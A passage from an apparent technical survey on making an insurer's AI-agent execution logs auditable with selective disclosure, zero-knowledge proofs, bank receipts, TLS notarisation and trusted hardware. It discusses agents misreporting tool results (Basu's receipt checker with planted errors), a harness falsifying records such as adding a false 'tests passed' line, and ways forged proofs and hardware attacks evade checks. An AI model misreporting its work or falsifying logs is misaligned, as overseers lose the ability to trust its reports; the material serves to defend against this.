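This is more flexible than having the writer put a commitment in the log. The writer only has to sign numbers as numbers, without guessing which will need a range proof later. Because *C* is fresh for each disclosure, it can't be used to link two of them. The proof also covers the recipient's name and a one-time value, which prevents reuse. The reinsurer can't remove the approval reference before passing the disclosure on, because it never receives the signature needed to make a new proof. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (Tezuka and Tanaka, 2022) also lists the unlinkable redactable signatures in its comparison as allowing only one round of redaction.

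BBS is not transparent, so the reinsurer can see that the entry has eight fields and which positions are hidden. This is useful in an audit, but the number of fields could also hint at whose record it is, so Looker and colleagues recommend padding all records to the same length. Bormann fills each empty position with a fixed, public decoy value. A hidden decoy looks like any other hidden field, but the insurer can reveal it to show that the position was empty, which a typical SD-JWT decoy does not allow.

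### Size, speed and status

On the curve that Looker and colleagues specify, a signature is one 48-byte point and one 32-byte number, or 80 bytes in total. A disclosure takes 272 bytes plus 32 for every hidden field. The reinsurer's disclosure takes 464 bytes, and committing to the amount should add about 80. Proving the two ranges with Bulletproofs would add another 832 bytes, for a total of roughly 1.4 kilobytes. Frigo and shelat measured BBS+, a closely related scheme, with 100 fields, of which the holder showed three. Making the proof took 10.2 milliseconds and checking it took 8.

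BBS is still a draft specification. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (IETF, 2026) is revision 10, from January, and had no RFC number and an expiry date of 12 July 2026. It is a research group's draft and is intended to become an informational document, not a standard. Bormann's committed fields depend on another draft, *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), which also lets a signer sign fields without seeing them.

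### Proving that an ordinary signature is valid

Frigo and shelat at Google took a different approach because organisations that issue identity documents often own signing hardware that supports only older signatures. Their system, Longfellow, leaves the signer's side unchanged. The holder proves, inside a circuit, that a hidden document has some property and a valid signature under ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme.

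Earlier systems of this kind took about one to three minutes to make a proof. ECDSA is difficult partly because it works modulo a particular large prime that most proof systems don't handle well, and imitating its arithmetic takes 40 to 100 times as many operations. Longfellow calculates modulo that prime directly. For SHA-256, it switches to arithmetic better suited to bits, which is almost ten times as fast. Using separate circuits would let a cheating prover give one document to the signature check and another to the hash check, so both circuits also compute a checksum of the shared data under a random key, and the results have to match.

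Frigo and shelat measured these times on one core of a server processor:

| Statement | Prove | Check |
|---|---|---|
| BBS+ signature, 3 of 100 fields shown | 10.2 ms | 8 ms |
| ECDSA signature on a known hash | 58.8 ms | 6.1 ms |
| simple 183-byte credential, holder over 18 | 332 ms | not given |
| standard identity document of up to 2,231 bytes, holder over 18 | 1.15 s | 0.52 s |

On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, generating the proof for the identity document took 1.17 seconds and checking it took 0.68 seconds. Hashing the document takes the largest share of that time. The proof for the simple credential is 291 kilobytes, several hundred times the size of a BBS disclosure of a record with eight fields. Longfellow needs no trusted setup.

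Longfellow is further along in practice than BBS with range proofs. Mohnblatt describes its use for age checks in Google Wallet. Google's *Longfellow ZK* (2025) mentions two independent security reviews then in progress. In July, Frigo and shelat published a revised specification, *Longfellow ZK* (2026), which is also an informational draft.

### What Longfellow would need for an agent's log

The writer would have to sign with ECDSA, or someone would have to build a circuit for another signature. VeritasActa's demonstration, for example, uses Ed25519, which needs different arithmetic and a different hash function.

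The circuit would also have to find the right field. Identity documents use a binary format called CBOR. If an execution record used it too, a client's letter quoted in the prompt could contain the same bytes as an amount field of 100 euros, and a circuit that searched only for those bytes might read the wrong amount. Frigo and shelat's circuit avoids this error by computing where each item begins and where it belongs in the document's structure. A fixed layout, as in their 183-byte credential, makes this step unnecessary.

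Long prompts are a bigger problem, because proving the hash of about 2,000 bytes took 286 milliseconds, so a 100-kilobyte prompt would take around 14 seconds. The writer can avoid this by signing only a salted hash of the prompt, as SD-JWT does. Identity documents also use salted hashes, and Longfellow already opens one inside the circuit. For entry 5, the circuit would check the writer's signature, open the hash of the amount and compare the amount with 10,000. It wouldn't need the second signature that ties an identity document to a phone. An insurer with SD-JWT entries signed with ECDSA could therefore add zero-knowledge proofs later, even for payments made before it planned to.

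Nobody appears to have built this yet. VeritasActa proposes attaching Longfellow proofs to agent receipts, but its demonstration contains only a placeholder. The proofs also serve a different purpose, which is to prove a fact about the person behind an action. The proposal puts the receipt's hash into the proof so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The circuit would also have to open the receipt's commitment to the person's identity, because otherwise a proof about somebody else's credential would pass.

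Slides on Longfellow from an IETF (2026) meeting in July argue that the need to tie credentials to phones and support older systems rules out BBS. This objection carries less weight for a new log, where the insurer can choose its own signing software. (The slides also object to new elliptic-curve schemes because of quantum computers.)

### Proving the order of entries

Derler and colleagues also combine redaction with zero-knowledge proofs, but they use the proofs for the order of the entries instead of their contents. The writer commits to each entry's position, so *C*₄ is a commitment to 4 and *C*₇ is a commitment to 7. It attaches each commitment to its entry and signs the resulting set with a redactable signature for sets. It also gives the insurer the random numbers used to make the commitments.

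If the insurer shows only entries 4 and 7, it removes the other six and proves that the position in *C*₄ is no larger than the one in *C*₇. *C*₇ − *C*₄ is a commitment to 3, so a proof that this number isn't negative is enough. The regulator learns the order but not the positions or how many entries are missing. (Because the rule also accepts equal positions, the regulator's software should reject an entry that appears twice.)

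With some range proofs, the signature's size grows only in proportion to the number of entries. Others add a factor that grows slowly with the log's maximum length. The drawback is that only people with the random numbers can redact.

The scheme is transparent, so it has the drawback for audits discussed earlier. The commitments could also reduce that drawback, though Derler and colleagues don't propose this. The insurer could reveal the difference between the random numbers for entries 4 and 5. This would open *C*₅ − *C*₄ to 1 and prove that the writer signed nothing between the approval and the payment.

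### Does unlinkability help an audit?

Unlinkability could stop the client and the reinsurer from matching their copies of entry 5, so the reinsurer wouldn't learn whose claim the payment settled. It could also prevent partners from combining their records to work out which employee approved which payments.

For identity documents, the issuer is also a threat. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the claim, from a text on the EU's digital identity wallet, that salted hashes can't fully prevent issuers from linking a person's activities. For the insurer's log, though, the issuer is the insurer's own software, and the insurer already knows whose claim it paid.

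The BBS disclosure above is linkable because it shows the approval reference, the kind of linking data that Derler and colleagues expect in real documents. An exact time would have the same effect. Looker and colleagues guarantee unlinkability only for the proof itself, not for the disclosed fields. To keep its disclosures unlinkable, the insurer would have to show only values that many payments share, such as "approved by a person: yes".

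Unlinkability would let the insurer show the reinsurer one correct payment a thousand times and present it as a thousand payments, because the reinsurer couldn't detect the repetition. A regulator investigating a complaint also needs to know that the approval and payment it sees concern the same claim. The insurer can prove this without revealing the claim number by committing to the number in each entry and showing that the difference between the committed values is zero.

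*BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes a compromise. Each signature covers a secret number, from which the holder computes a pseudonym for each context, such as "reinsurer" or "regulator". The pseudonym stays the same within a context, but pseudonyms from different contexts can't be matched without the secret. In the paper's invented example, a buyer of hazardous chemicals uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so vendors can't link its purchases from them to its purchases elsewhere. The vendors report all sales to a monitor, which receives the secret and can use it to total the buyer's purchases.

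If every log entry had its own secret, the reinsurer would notice a repeated payment, and a court with the secret could match the reinsurer's copy to the regulator's. This works only if the signer gives each event only one secret. An insurer that controls the signing key could sign entry 5 twice, with two secrets, and count it as two payments.

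## Which method fits which disclosure?

The insurer could answer many requests about entry 5 with more than one method. The table compares the methods for an entry with eight fields. Salted-hash redaction covers both SD-JWT and the Merkle scheme. A general proof is one that can handle almost any program, as Longfellow's proof system can.

| | Salted-hash redaction | Transparent redactable signature | BBS-type signature | General zero-knowledge proof |
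|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | the shown fields, and roughly how many others exist | only the shown fields | the shown fields, and the number and positions of the others | only that the statement is true |
| Kinds of statement | "this field has this value" | the same, and in some schemes the order of entries | the same, plus ranges, sums and matches between hidden numbers | anything a program can check |
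| Proof size | up to 344 bytes of hashes, plus salts and a signature | 512 bytes with an RSA accumulator, plus a signature | 272 bytes plus 32 per hidden field; about 1.4 KB with a cap | a few hundred bytes to about 300 KB |
| Time | under 1 ms | a few ms with accumulators, up to a minute for large trees | about 10 ms | about 0.3 to 10 s |
| Setup trust | none | none beyond the writer | none | none in some systems; in others, someone must destroy secret random numbers |
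| Changes at signing | salt and hash each field | new signature scheme | new signature scheme, with amounts signed as numbers | often none |
| Quantum computers | safe with a suitable signature | RSA version open to forgery | open to forgery, but hidden fields stay secret | depends on the proof system and the signature |

The times come from different machines, so only large differences between them mean much. Signing an SD-JWT credential, showing 5 of its 20 fields and checking the result took 0.298 milliseconds on a cloud server in *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (Fujie and Suzuki, 2026). *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes* reports that times often vary tenfold with the hardware, the scheme and the programming language. A smartwatch needed about 1.5 seconds to present a credential with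 the fastest unlinkable version of BBS.

Published proof sizes also need checking. Fujie and Suzuki cite a literature review for a figure of roughly 140 bytes for any BBS+ proof. That figure can't apply to the current BBS format, in which a proof takes 272 bytes even when it hides nothing. For general proofs, *PCC* (2026), a design for anonymous credentials, reports 7.344 kilobytes for every policy it tested, regardless of complexity.

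Accumulators suit entries with many fields. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes an accumulator-based version of SD-JWT whose disclosures are 93 percent smaller when the holder shows one field out of 100. Checking them takes a few milliseconds.

Salted hashes are the easiest to introduce because they work with any signature scheme, as Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Selective Disclosure Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials*. BBS faces a regulatory obstacle in Europe because it uses pairings, which SOG-IS, a group of government agencies that agrees on acceptable cryptography, has not approved. Buldini and colleagues also tested a pairing-based scheme by Sanders. Each disclosure in that scheme contains four curve points, regardless of how many fields stay hidden, but the public key grows with the square of the number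 of fields. They classify the scheme as unable to prove conditions such as a value being under a cap.

### Four requests

Suppose a regulator asks the insurer to show that a person approved the payment. Salted-hash redaction is enough. The clerk opens the approval reference in entry 5 and the matching fields in entry 4, which contains the claims handler's approval. A BBS signature would also work, but revealing the unique reference would remove its main advantage, unlinkability. A transparent scheme would only add the ability to hide that other fields exist, which the regulator has no reason to want.

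The reinsurer asks whether the amount was within the cap. The insurer can answer with redaction only if the writer recorded the result of that check when it ran, and the reinsurer then has to trust the insurer's software. A range proof removes the need for that trust and takes milliseconds. The insurer can base it on a commitment in the log or on a BBS signature. If the log contains only salted hashes, the insurer needs a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof.

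The reinsurer also asks for the day's total. Say there were three payments, of 7,350, 1,200 and 430 euros, each with a signed Pedersen commitment. The reinsurer adds the commitments:

*C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ = 8,980*G* + (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)*H*

The insurer reveals the total, 8,980, and the sum of the three random numbers. The reinsurer checks that these two numbers give the same point as adding the three commitments. It can't work out the individual amounts because it never sees the individual random numbers. Each commitment also needs a range proof to rule out negative amounts. BBS signatures allow the same addition with fresh commitments.

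In both cases, the reinsurer can add up only the payments it receives. A general proof can cover every entry under the day's Merkle root, so the insurer can't leave out a logged payment. Bing and colleagues needed nine seconds for a whole session, which gives a rough idea of how long this would take.

Finally, a competitor of the client complains of favouritism, and the regulator asks the insurer to show that the prompt contained no instruction to favour a client. None of these methods can do that. A program can check that the prompt doesn't contain the client's name or the word "favour", and a general proof can show the result. But the instruction "settle claims from gold-card holders without further questions" would pass this check. Proving a language model's verdict on the prompt wouldn't settle the question either.

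*Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs of what a model computed with two kinds of evidence that add less overhead. Protected hardware adds little delay, but auditors have to trust it, and it has known weaknesses. Signed logs add almost no delay, but they don't prove that the computation was correct.

The insurer can prove something narrower if the writer keeps its standing instructions in one field and the client's documents in another, and commits to a hash of the instructions. The insurer can then prove that the instructions in entry 5 match those in every other claim that month without showing them, just as it can match hidden claim numbers. This rules out a special instruction in that field for one client. It doesn't rule out instructions that favour a whole group, or an instruction hidden in the client's documents, so somebody still has to read the prompt to answer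 the full question.

### Receipts instead of proofs

Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that proofs are the wrong tool for personal agents. A proof can show that a model computed its reply correctly, but not that the reply is true. Basu adds that proving takes minutes per query and usually needs special hardware.

Basu's alternative, NabaOS, checks what an agent tells its user against what its tools returned:

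1. The model asks for a tool, and the runtime, the software around the model, runs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as names or prices. It protects the receipt with a code made from a secret key.
3. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its reply and marks the source of each factual claim.
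4. A checker compares the claims with the receipts.

If the agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt lists three, the checker flags the claim. The model can't forge a receipt because it never has access to the key.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted replies in four languages, of which 1,200 contained planted errors. The rates of detection were:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
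| reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| false claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| wrong fact | 89.1% |
| wrong count | 87.6% |
| inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| invented source | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply, within Basu's limit of 15. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the rates in the table, which is 87 percent. That is still higher than the 68 percent caught by the best alternative in the test, a trained classifier. Basu acknowledges that planted errors may differ from those agents make in practice.

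Basu's case against proofs is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it compares receipts only with proofs of a model's whole computation, such as zkLLM. A range proof about a signed amount takes about as long as Basu's check, so the speed objection doesn't apply to it.

The receipts also have a weakness as evidence for outsiders. The code is an HMAC, which the runtime computes from the message and a secret key *k*:

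code = HMAC(*k*, identifier ‖ tool ‖ input hash ‖ output hash ‖ time)

Checking the code means computing it again with the same *k*, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is harmless in a user's own runtime, because the user wants to catch the model's errors and has no reason to forge receipts. But in an audit, the regulator needs protection against the insurer. The regulator can't check the receipts unless the insurer shares *k*. Even then, the regulator can't rule out that the insurer forged them, and the insurer can later accuse the regulator of forging them.

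Replacing the HMAC with a digital signature would let the regulator check receipts without being able to forge them, and would add very little time. The insurer could still forge receipts if it held the signing key.

The formula also leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number of results invalidates the code. Someone could therefore change three results to five in a stored receipt, and the code would still be valid. The hashes are unsalted, like those in Sharif's draft.

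An insurer could reasonably use both approaches. Receipts could stop the agent from telling the client in entry 7 that it had paid 7,530 euros when it had paid 7,350. Redaction or a range proof could then show outsiders what the log contains.

### What auditors can infer

Even a flawless disclosure reveals more than the fields it shows, because the recipient can also see how many are hidden. Buldini and colleagues describe a patient who shows an employer only two of the 20 test results in a health record. The employer may conclude from the large number of hidden results that the patient has a chronic illness. Decoys give limited help, because the recipient still learns the maximum number of real fields.

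The choice of signing key can also reveal information. Looker and colleagues warn that if a signer uses a separate key for a small group of people, anyone can trace those people's BBS proofs to the group. An insurer with a separate key for its wealthiest clients would reveal that a payment went to one of them, even if it hid every field.

Timing can identify a payment in two ways. Anyone who has seen the client's bank statement may recognise entry 5 by the exact second of the transfer. The time software takes to make a proof can also depend on the hidden values, so Looker and colleagues call for software whose running time doesn't depend on those values. Trail of Bits' audit of Longfellow's software, *Google Longfellow* (2025), lists a possible leak of this kind among its less serious findings.

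The auditor sees the predicate, so its wording can leak information. If the insurer usually proves "at most 10,000 euros" but proves "at most 7,500" for entry 5, the reinsurer learns that this payment was at most 7,500. The insurer can avoid this by agreeing in advance on one cap for all payments.

Recipients can also learn more by combining answers with each other or with what they already know. If the reinsurer gets the day's total at noon and again at one o'clock, and the insurer made only one payment in between, the reinsurer can subtract to find that payment's amount. On a day with two payments, a client who learns the total can subtract their own payment to find the other. Limits on requests therefore have to apply across all auditors, since they can share what they learn.

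Free text is the hardest to control. A clerk may remove the recipient from entry 5 and then disclose entry 7, where the letter begins "Dear Ms Novak". A search for the name would catch that, but not a description such as "the cellist who broke her wrist in the tram accident". The signature remains valid either way, so someone has to read the text before the insurer releases it.

### When a log teaches a rival

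A detailed log can also reveal how an agent does its work. In *REDACT*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested whether outsiders could copy an agent's private skills from its traces, which are much like execution records. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that might contain a formula for valuing a company or the steps for screening a drug.

The experiment used 154 skills and 75 tasks in seven fields. One agent solved the tasks with the skills. Other agents saw only its traces and either turned them into new skills or used similar traces as examples. The table shows the average share of each task's steps that agents completed, across six commercial models.

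| What the agents had | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| no skills | 68.0% |
| traces rewritten for protection | 65.5 to 67.5% |
| raw traces | 71.8 to 73.7% |
| the original skills | 76.5% |

Raw traces gave outsiders 44.7 to 67.1 percent of the skills' benefit. The agents worked on the same tasks recorded in the traces, so these results don't show how well the copied skills would work on new tasks.

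To protect a trace, a language model first lists the formulas, thresholds and tool choices that the owner wants to keep private. A model then rewrites the trace in vaguer terms. The rewritten traces gave outsiders no advantage and kept at least 91 percent of final answers, tool names and other audit evidence, but they still contained 29.4 percent of the listed items. When the model rewrote traces without the list, one copying method still provided 51.6 percent of the skills' benefit.

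Having more traces also helps someone trying to copy from them. With Claude Opus 4.6, going from one example trace to eight raised the share of fully solved tasks from 52.0 to 57.5 percent with raw traces, and from 47.8 to 52.5 percent with rewritten ones. An insurer that releases a few records to each of many auditors may therefore give away more than it expects.

A redactable signature permits only deletion, so it doesn't allow this remedy. Changing "pay at once below 8,000 euros" to "apply the payment threshold" would make the signature check fail. Xu and colleagues also insert harmless actions as a watermark, which helps the owner detect models trained on the traces. In an audit, these would be false entries because the agent never took those actions.

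The insurer could instead keep its thresholds and formulas in separate fields and delete those fields. The main comparison in *REDACT* doesn't include traces with deletions alone, so it doesn't show how well this would work. If the insurer also provides a paraphrase, it should label it as one and send it with the signed fields.

### Errors in proof software

Even when the mathematics of a proof system is sound, one missing equation in a circuit can make the software accept a proof of a false statement. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* describes such a gap in RISC Zero's zkVM, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. A cheating prover could produce a valid proof that the remainder of 7 divided by 5 was 0 instead of 2. With a similar error in a range check, the insurer could prove that 50,000 is at most 10,000.

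OtterSec (2026) found a different error in several such systems, where the Fiat–Shamir hash didn't cover every value the prover supplied. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, the researchers found this error in six systems by different teams.

Some failures come from the setup. Groth16, a proof system with very small proofs, needs a trusted setup in two phases. zkSecurity describes real attacks on systems whose developers left out all contributions to the second phase.

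The program that a proof covers can also be wrong, as Google found in 2026. Its researchers wanted to show they had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography without publishing the circuit. They proved that a simulator had tested the hidden circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a better circuit.

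The forgery exploited two bugs in the simulator. The simulator didn't check that each operation's code was valid, and certain invalid codes made it carry out a resource-intensive operation without counting it. It also allowed an operation to use the same quantum bit as input and output, which a real quantum circuit can't do. The forged proof gave a count of zero resource-intensive operations, when the circuit used almost six million. Google's original software accepted the proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from an honest one. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand.

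An insurer could exploit a log-checking program in the same way, by feeding it a malformed entry that the program misreads. With redaction, the regulator would see the malformed entry, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would hide it.

Longfellow has had serious flaws too. The 2025 audit by Trail of Bits lists 13 findings, two of high severity. One of these allowed a prover to bypass the check on a document's attributes, which an insurer would need to verify the amount.

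Cantina advises anyone who relies on proofs to have a way to stop accepting them quickly, because attacks are often impossible to detect directly. A regulator could also demand to see a random sample of the underlying entries in full. If 1 percent of the proofs were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false proof with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Only the sampled entries would lose privacy.

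### What a quantum computer would forge, and what it would reveal

According to Trail of Bits, Google's researchers concluded that an early quantum computer could break an elliptic-curve key in as little as nine minutes. The computer's owner could compute the writer's private key from the public key, then sign a false version of entry 5 dated 2026, using ECDSA, Ed25519 or BBS. The owner could also open a Pedersen commitment to any amount.

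Looker and colleagues explain that a quantum computer would not reveal the hidden fields in a BBS proof. It would not reveal the amounts in Pedersen commitments either, so a reinsurer that stores today's disclosures can't use one to uncover the amounts later.

A disclosure also keeps its value as evidence if the regulator can show that it arrived before such machines existed. One that first appears later would need other support, such as an old checkpoint held by someone else.

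Salted hashes don't hide data perfectly, but they should still protect it well against quantum computers. A known quantum search method would reduce the work of finding a 128-bit salt from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which is still impractical because the steps have to run largely one after another. Longer salts would add more safety. Only the signature needs replacing. One option is ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard that the US government published in 2024, which has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes.

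Transparent redaction can also resist quantum computers. The scheme of Brzuska and colleagues works with ordinary signatures, so the writer could use ML-DSA there too, but the 37 signatures for entry 5 would take up about 90 kilobytes.

A general proof resists quantum attacks only if both the proof system and the signature inside it do. Longfellow's proofs resist them because they rely on hash functions, but the ECDSA signatures they cover don't. *PCC* describes a version with quantum-resistant signatures, but its 7.344-kilobyte proofs come from Halo2, which relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could forge the proofs without forging a signature.

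## Does a valid proof mean the record is true?

Suppose the agent paid 73,500 euros for the claim and the insurer's software logged 7,350. A misplaced decimal point in the payment tool could cause this, or somebody might want to hide a payment above the cap. The writer salts and hashes 7,350, builds the tree over the eight fields and signs the root. When the clerk later opens the amount for the regulator, the regulator's software hashes the salt with 7,350, recomputes the root and finds a valid signature.

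The range proof doesn't catch the error either. The commitment in the log contains 7,350, so the proof verifies, although the real payment was more than seven times the cap. The signature, hash function and proof system all worked as designed. The signature establishes that the holder of the writer's key signed 7,350, and the proof establishes that the signed number is at most 10,000, but neither establishes how much money left the account.

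Source integrity is the assurance that a recorded value is the real one, which a signature alone doesn't provide. Disclosing more of the record doesn't provide it either. Entry 6 contains the bank's confirmation, but the same software writes that entry and could repeat the wrong figure. The client can compare the disclosed amount with a bank statement, but may not report receiving ten times too much. The reinsurer sees only a commitment and a proof, and has nothing to compare them with.

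### Records with a single writer

Most agents today leave an auditor in the reinsurer's position. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all of them, the only writer of the record is the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. None of the sixteen keeps a record that an outsider could check against something the harness didn't write. Three keep audit logs that come part of the way, but a reader still has to trust the harness. (Language models did the scoring. A second model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.)

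A hash chain doesn't protect against a writer that falsifies the record. In 28 test runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, such as a report that the tests had passed. The harness's hash chain verified every time because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

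Reading a record carefully helps only a little in judging whether it is true. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks. Three language models from different companies and a panel of people then read the records and answered questions about the runs. Claude Sonnet 5 identified what had gone wrong in 83 to 91 percent of runs, depending on which model had driven the agent. But the best of the three models noticed only half of the changes that Dai and colleagues made to records. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had independent support.

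An auditor therefore needs a second record of the same events, kept by a party that the audited operator does not control. For the payment in entry 5, the bank is the obvious candidate.

### A receipt from the bank

The bank receives the agent's order, so it knows the amount. It could write a receipt stating what it received and what it did, and sign it with its own key. The insurer could then withhold the receipt but not forge one.

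The bank could also keep the insurer from withholding the receipt. It would encrypt the receipt so that only chosen parties, such as the regulator, can read it, and publish the encrypted version in a public append-only log, which outsiders can check for deletions and rewriting. The regulator could then find and decrypt the receipt without the insurer's help. If a thief stole the bank's key, auditors could still trust receipts that the log accepted before the theft, because the thief could backdate a forged receipt but couldn't change the log's own timestamp.

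Receipts of this kind work well with selective disclosure. If the bank signs salted hashes of the fields, the insurer can show some fields and hide the rest, as it can with its own record. If the bank signs a Pedersen commitment to the amount, the insurer can use a range proof on that commitment to show that the amount is within the cap. It could not do this for the payment of 73,500 euros, because the cap minus the amount would be negative (−63,500 euros).

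All this relies on the bank's honesty. A bank that colludes with the insurer can sign a receipt for 7,350 euros. An auditor can make collusion harder by also asking for a receipt from the client's bank, which recorded the incoming transfer. But neither bank can vouch for what happened inside the insurer. No outside service takes part when the agent reads the claim (entry 2) or gets a claims handler's approval (entry 4), so nobody outside the insurer can sign a receipt for those steps.

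The bank also has little reason to go to this trouble for the insurer's auditors. Unless a regulator requires receipts or customers pay for them, the insurer may have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the bank changing its software.

### Notarising a web session

The insurer's software probably already looks up payments at the bank over an encrypted web connection, but a saved copy of that session isn't evidence of what the bank sent. TLS, the protocol that secures the connection, gives both ends the keys that authenticate the data, so the client can fabricate a transcript, as the open-source project TLSNotary explains. Basu's receipts have the same weakness because anyone who can check them can also forge them.

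TLSNotary solves this by bringing in another party, called the notary when it acts on behalf of absent auditors:

1. The insurer's software and the notary set up the connection to the bank together. Each holds only part of the client's secret keys. They use secure multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate with secrets that neither reveals to the other.
2. The insurer asks the bank for the details of the payment. The notary has to take part in the calculations, but it doesn't learn what the request or the reply contains.
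3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole transcript.
4. The insurer later opens the parts it wants to show. The auditor checks them against the notary's signature and confirms that the server belonged to the bank.

The insurer could reveal the payment reference and the amount while hiding its login details and account balance. The bank's reply would contain 73,500, and the insurer couldn't change that to 7,350 on its own. The bank doesn't need to change anything or even know about the notary. The client could use the same method, since TLSNotary's listed uses include proving receipt of a bank transfer without revealing login details.

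Agents often reach their language model over a web connection too, so the insurer could notarise those sessions to show that the provider's server returned a particular recommendation. This takes far less computation than proving what the model computed, but the auditor has to trust that the provider ran the model it advertises.

A notarised call to a language model typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The extra time depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Since agents usually resend the whole conversation with each request, the delay grows during a long session. It is faster to send the traffic through a program that runs in protected hardware and signs what passes through. But that program sees the text unencrypted, so this method suits public data such as exchange rates better than medical claims.

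How much the auditor has to trust the notary depends on who fills the role. According to TLSNotary's *public verifiability* (2026), an auditor who is online during the session can act as the notary and then needs to trust nobody else. Anyone absent has to trust the notary. A regulator can't attend every payment the insurer makes, so it would rely on a notary chosen in advance. If that notary colluded with the insurer, the two would hold all the client's keys between them and could invent any reply from the bank. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the notary itself or by requiring several independent organisations to share the role.

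Redaction can also mislead, and TLSNotary acknowledges that trust depends in part on the validity of any redactions. Suppose the insurer had split the 73,500 euros into two transfers of 7,350 and 66,150, and the bank's reply listed both. The insurer could reveal the first line and hide the second. Everything it showed would be genuine, but the auditor could miss the second transfer, so the auditor should insist on seeing how many transfers the reply contains.

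### Tying a proof to protected hardware

Gopalakrishna describes how to establish which program read the amount. The program runs inside protected hardware, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and issues an attestation, a signed document containing a hash of the loaded program. This hash is called the program's measurement. An auditor who knows the measurement of the approved program can tell whether that program was running.

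Sending an attestation along with a range proof isn't enough. The insurer could run the approved program on an honest payment, keep the attestation, and attach it to a range proof about a different commitment. Gopalakrishna prevents this by tying the two together in both directions:

1. The gateway, which checks the proofs, issues a one-time number.
2. The program in the protected hardware reads the amount and computes the commitment *C*.
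3. The hardware includes this hash in the attestation: SHA-384(*C* ‖ predicate ‖ version ‖ one-time number ‖ reference to the action).
4. The program makes the range proof and includes a hash of the attestation in the data that determine the Fiat–Shamir challenge.

If the insurer swaps the commitment, the hash in the attestation no longer matches. If it swaps the attestation, the challenge changes, so the range proof fails. The attestation and the proof must use the same one-time number, because otherwise the insurer could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. The governance team that signs the cap also signs the measurement of the permitted program, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own program.

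This construction has never run on real protected hardware. Gopalakrishna tested it only against a mock authority, which is ordinary software that signs attestations with a key anyone can derive. The tests show that the gateway carries out its six checks in order and rejects documents that don't match. They provide no evidence of security against an insurer that controls the machine. Real attestations would also be several kilobytes, compared with 608 bytes for the proof. The governance team would have to sign a new measurement for every new build of the program.

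Even on real hardware, an attestation would show which program ran but not what data it received. If the approved program reads 7,350 from the insurer's own payments table, it will produce a valid proof about the wrong number. Reading from the bank is better, but Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the intended platforms, have no network connection of their own, so all their data passes through the host machine, which the insurer may control. Gopalakrishna proposes running the encrypted connection from the bank all the way into the protected program and building the means of recognising the bank into the measured code. The host could then delay or block the data but not alter it. This part of the design has been specified but not built.

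The hardware can fail. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, states that the hardware is not designed to withstand attacks that need physical possession of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a device between a memory module and its slot. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which helps the attacker extract secrets. Fixing this requires changes to the hardware. An attacker who obtained the key that signs attestations could sign an attestation for a program that never ran.

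Such attacks are fairly unlikely against a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre. They matter more in an audit, because an insurer that keeps the hardware in its own building has all the access it needs to carry one out. A regulator should therefore prefer hardware held by a third party. That may not be enough for older machines, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts a secret that the attestations of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors rely on.

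### A trusted recorder next to the agent

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, put the recording into a separate part of the system that runs the agent. They divide the work among four components:

- The planner, which contains the language model, proposes actions.
- The gateway allows or denies each action and signs its decision.
- The effector carries out permitted actions and is the only component with the credentials to do so.
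- The recorder signs each event and adds it to a hash chain.

Before making a payment, the effector has to send the event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If *e* is the logged event and *m* is the payment, the rule is

Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*),

meaning that the recorder seals the event before the payment takes effect. The agent has no bank credentials, so it can't pay without going through the effector, and the effector can't pay without leaving an entry.

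In a prototype on a single machine, the extra steps increased the time for a simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. The checking software rejected every falsified log in 20,000 trials, half with actions that bypassed the gateway and half with altered, deleted or reordered events. Rhodes and Kang note that these results show the mechanism works, but not that it is secure, because the simulated attackers couldn't forge signatures.

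They also prove a limit on an attacker's chance of getting a log accepted when the system has broken one of its guarantees. It is at most

negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

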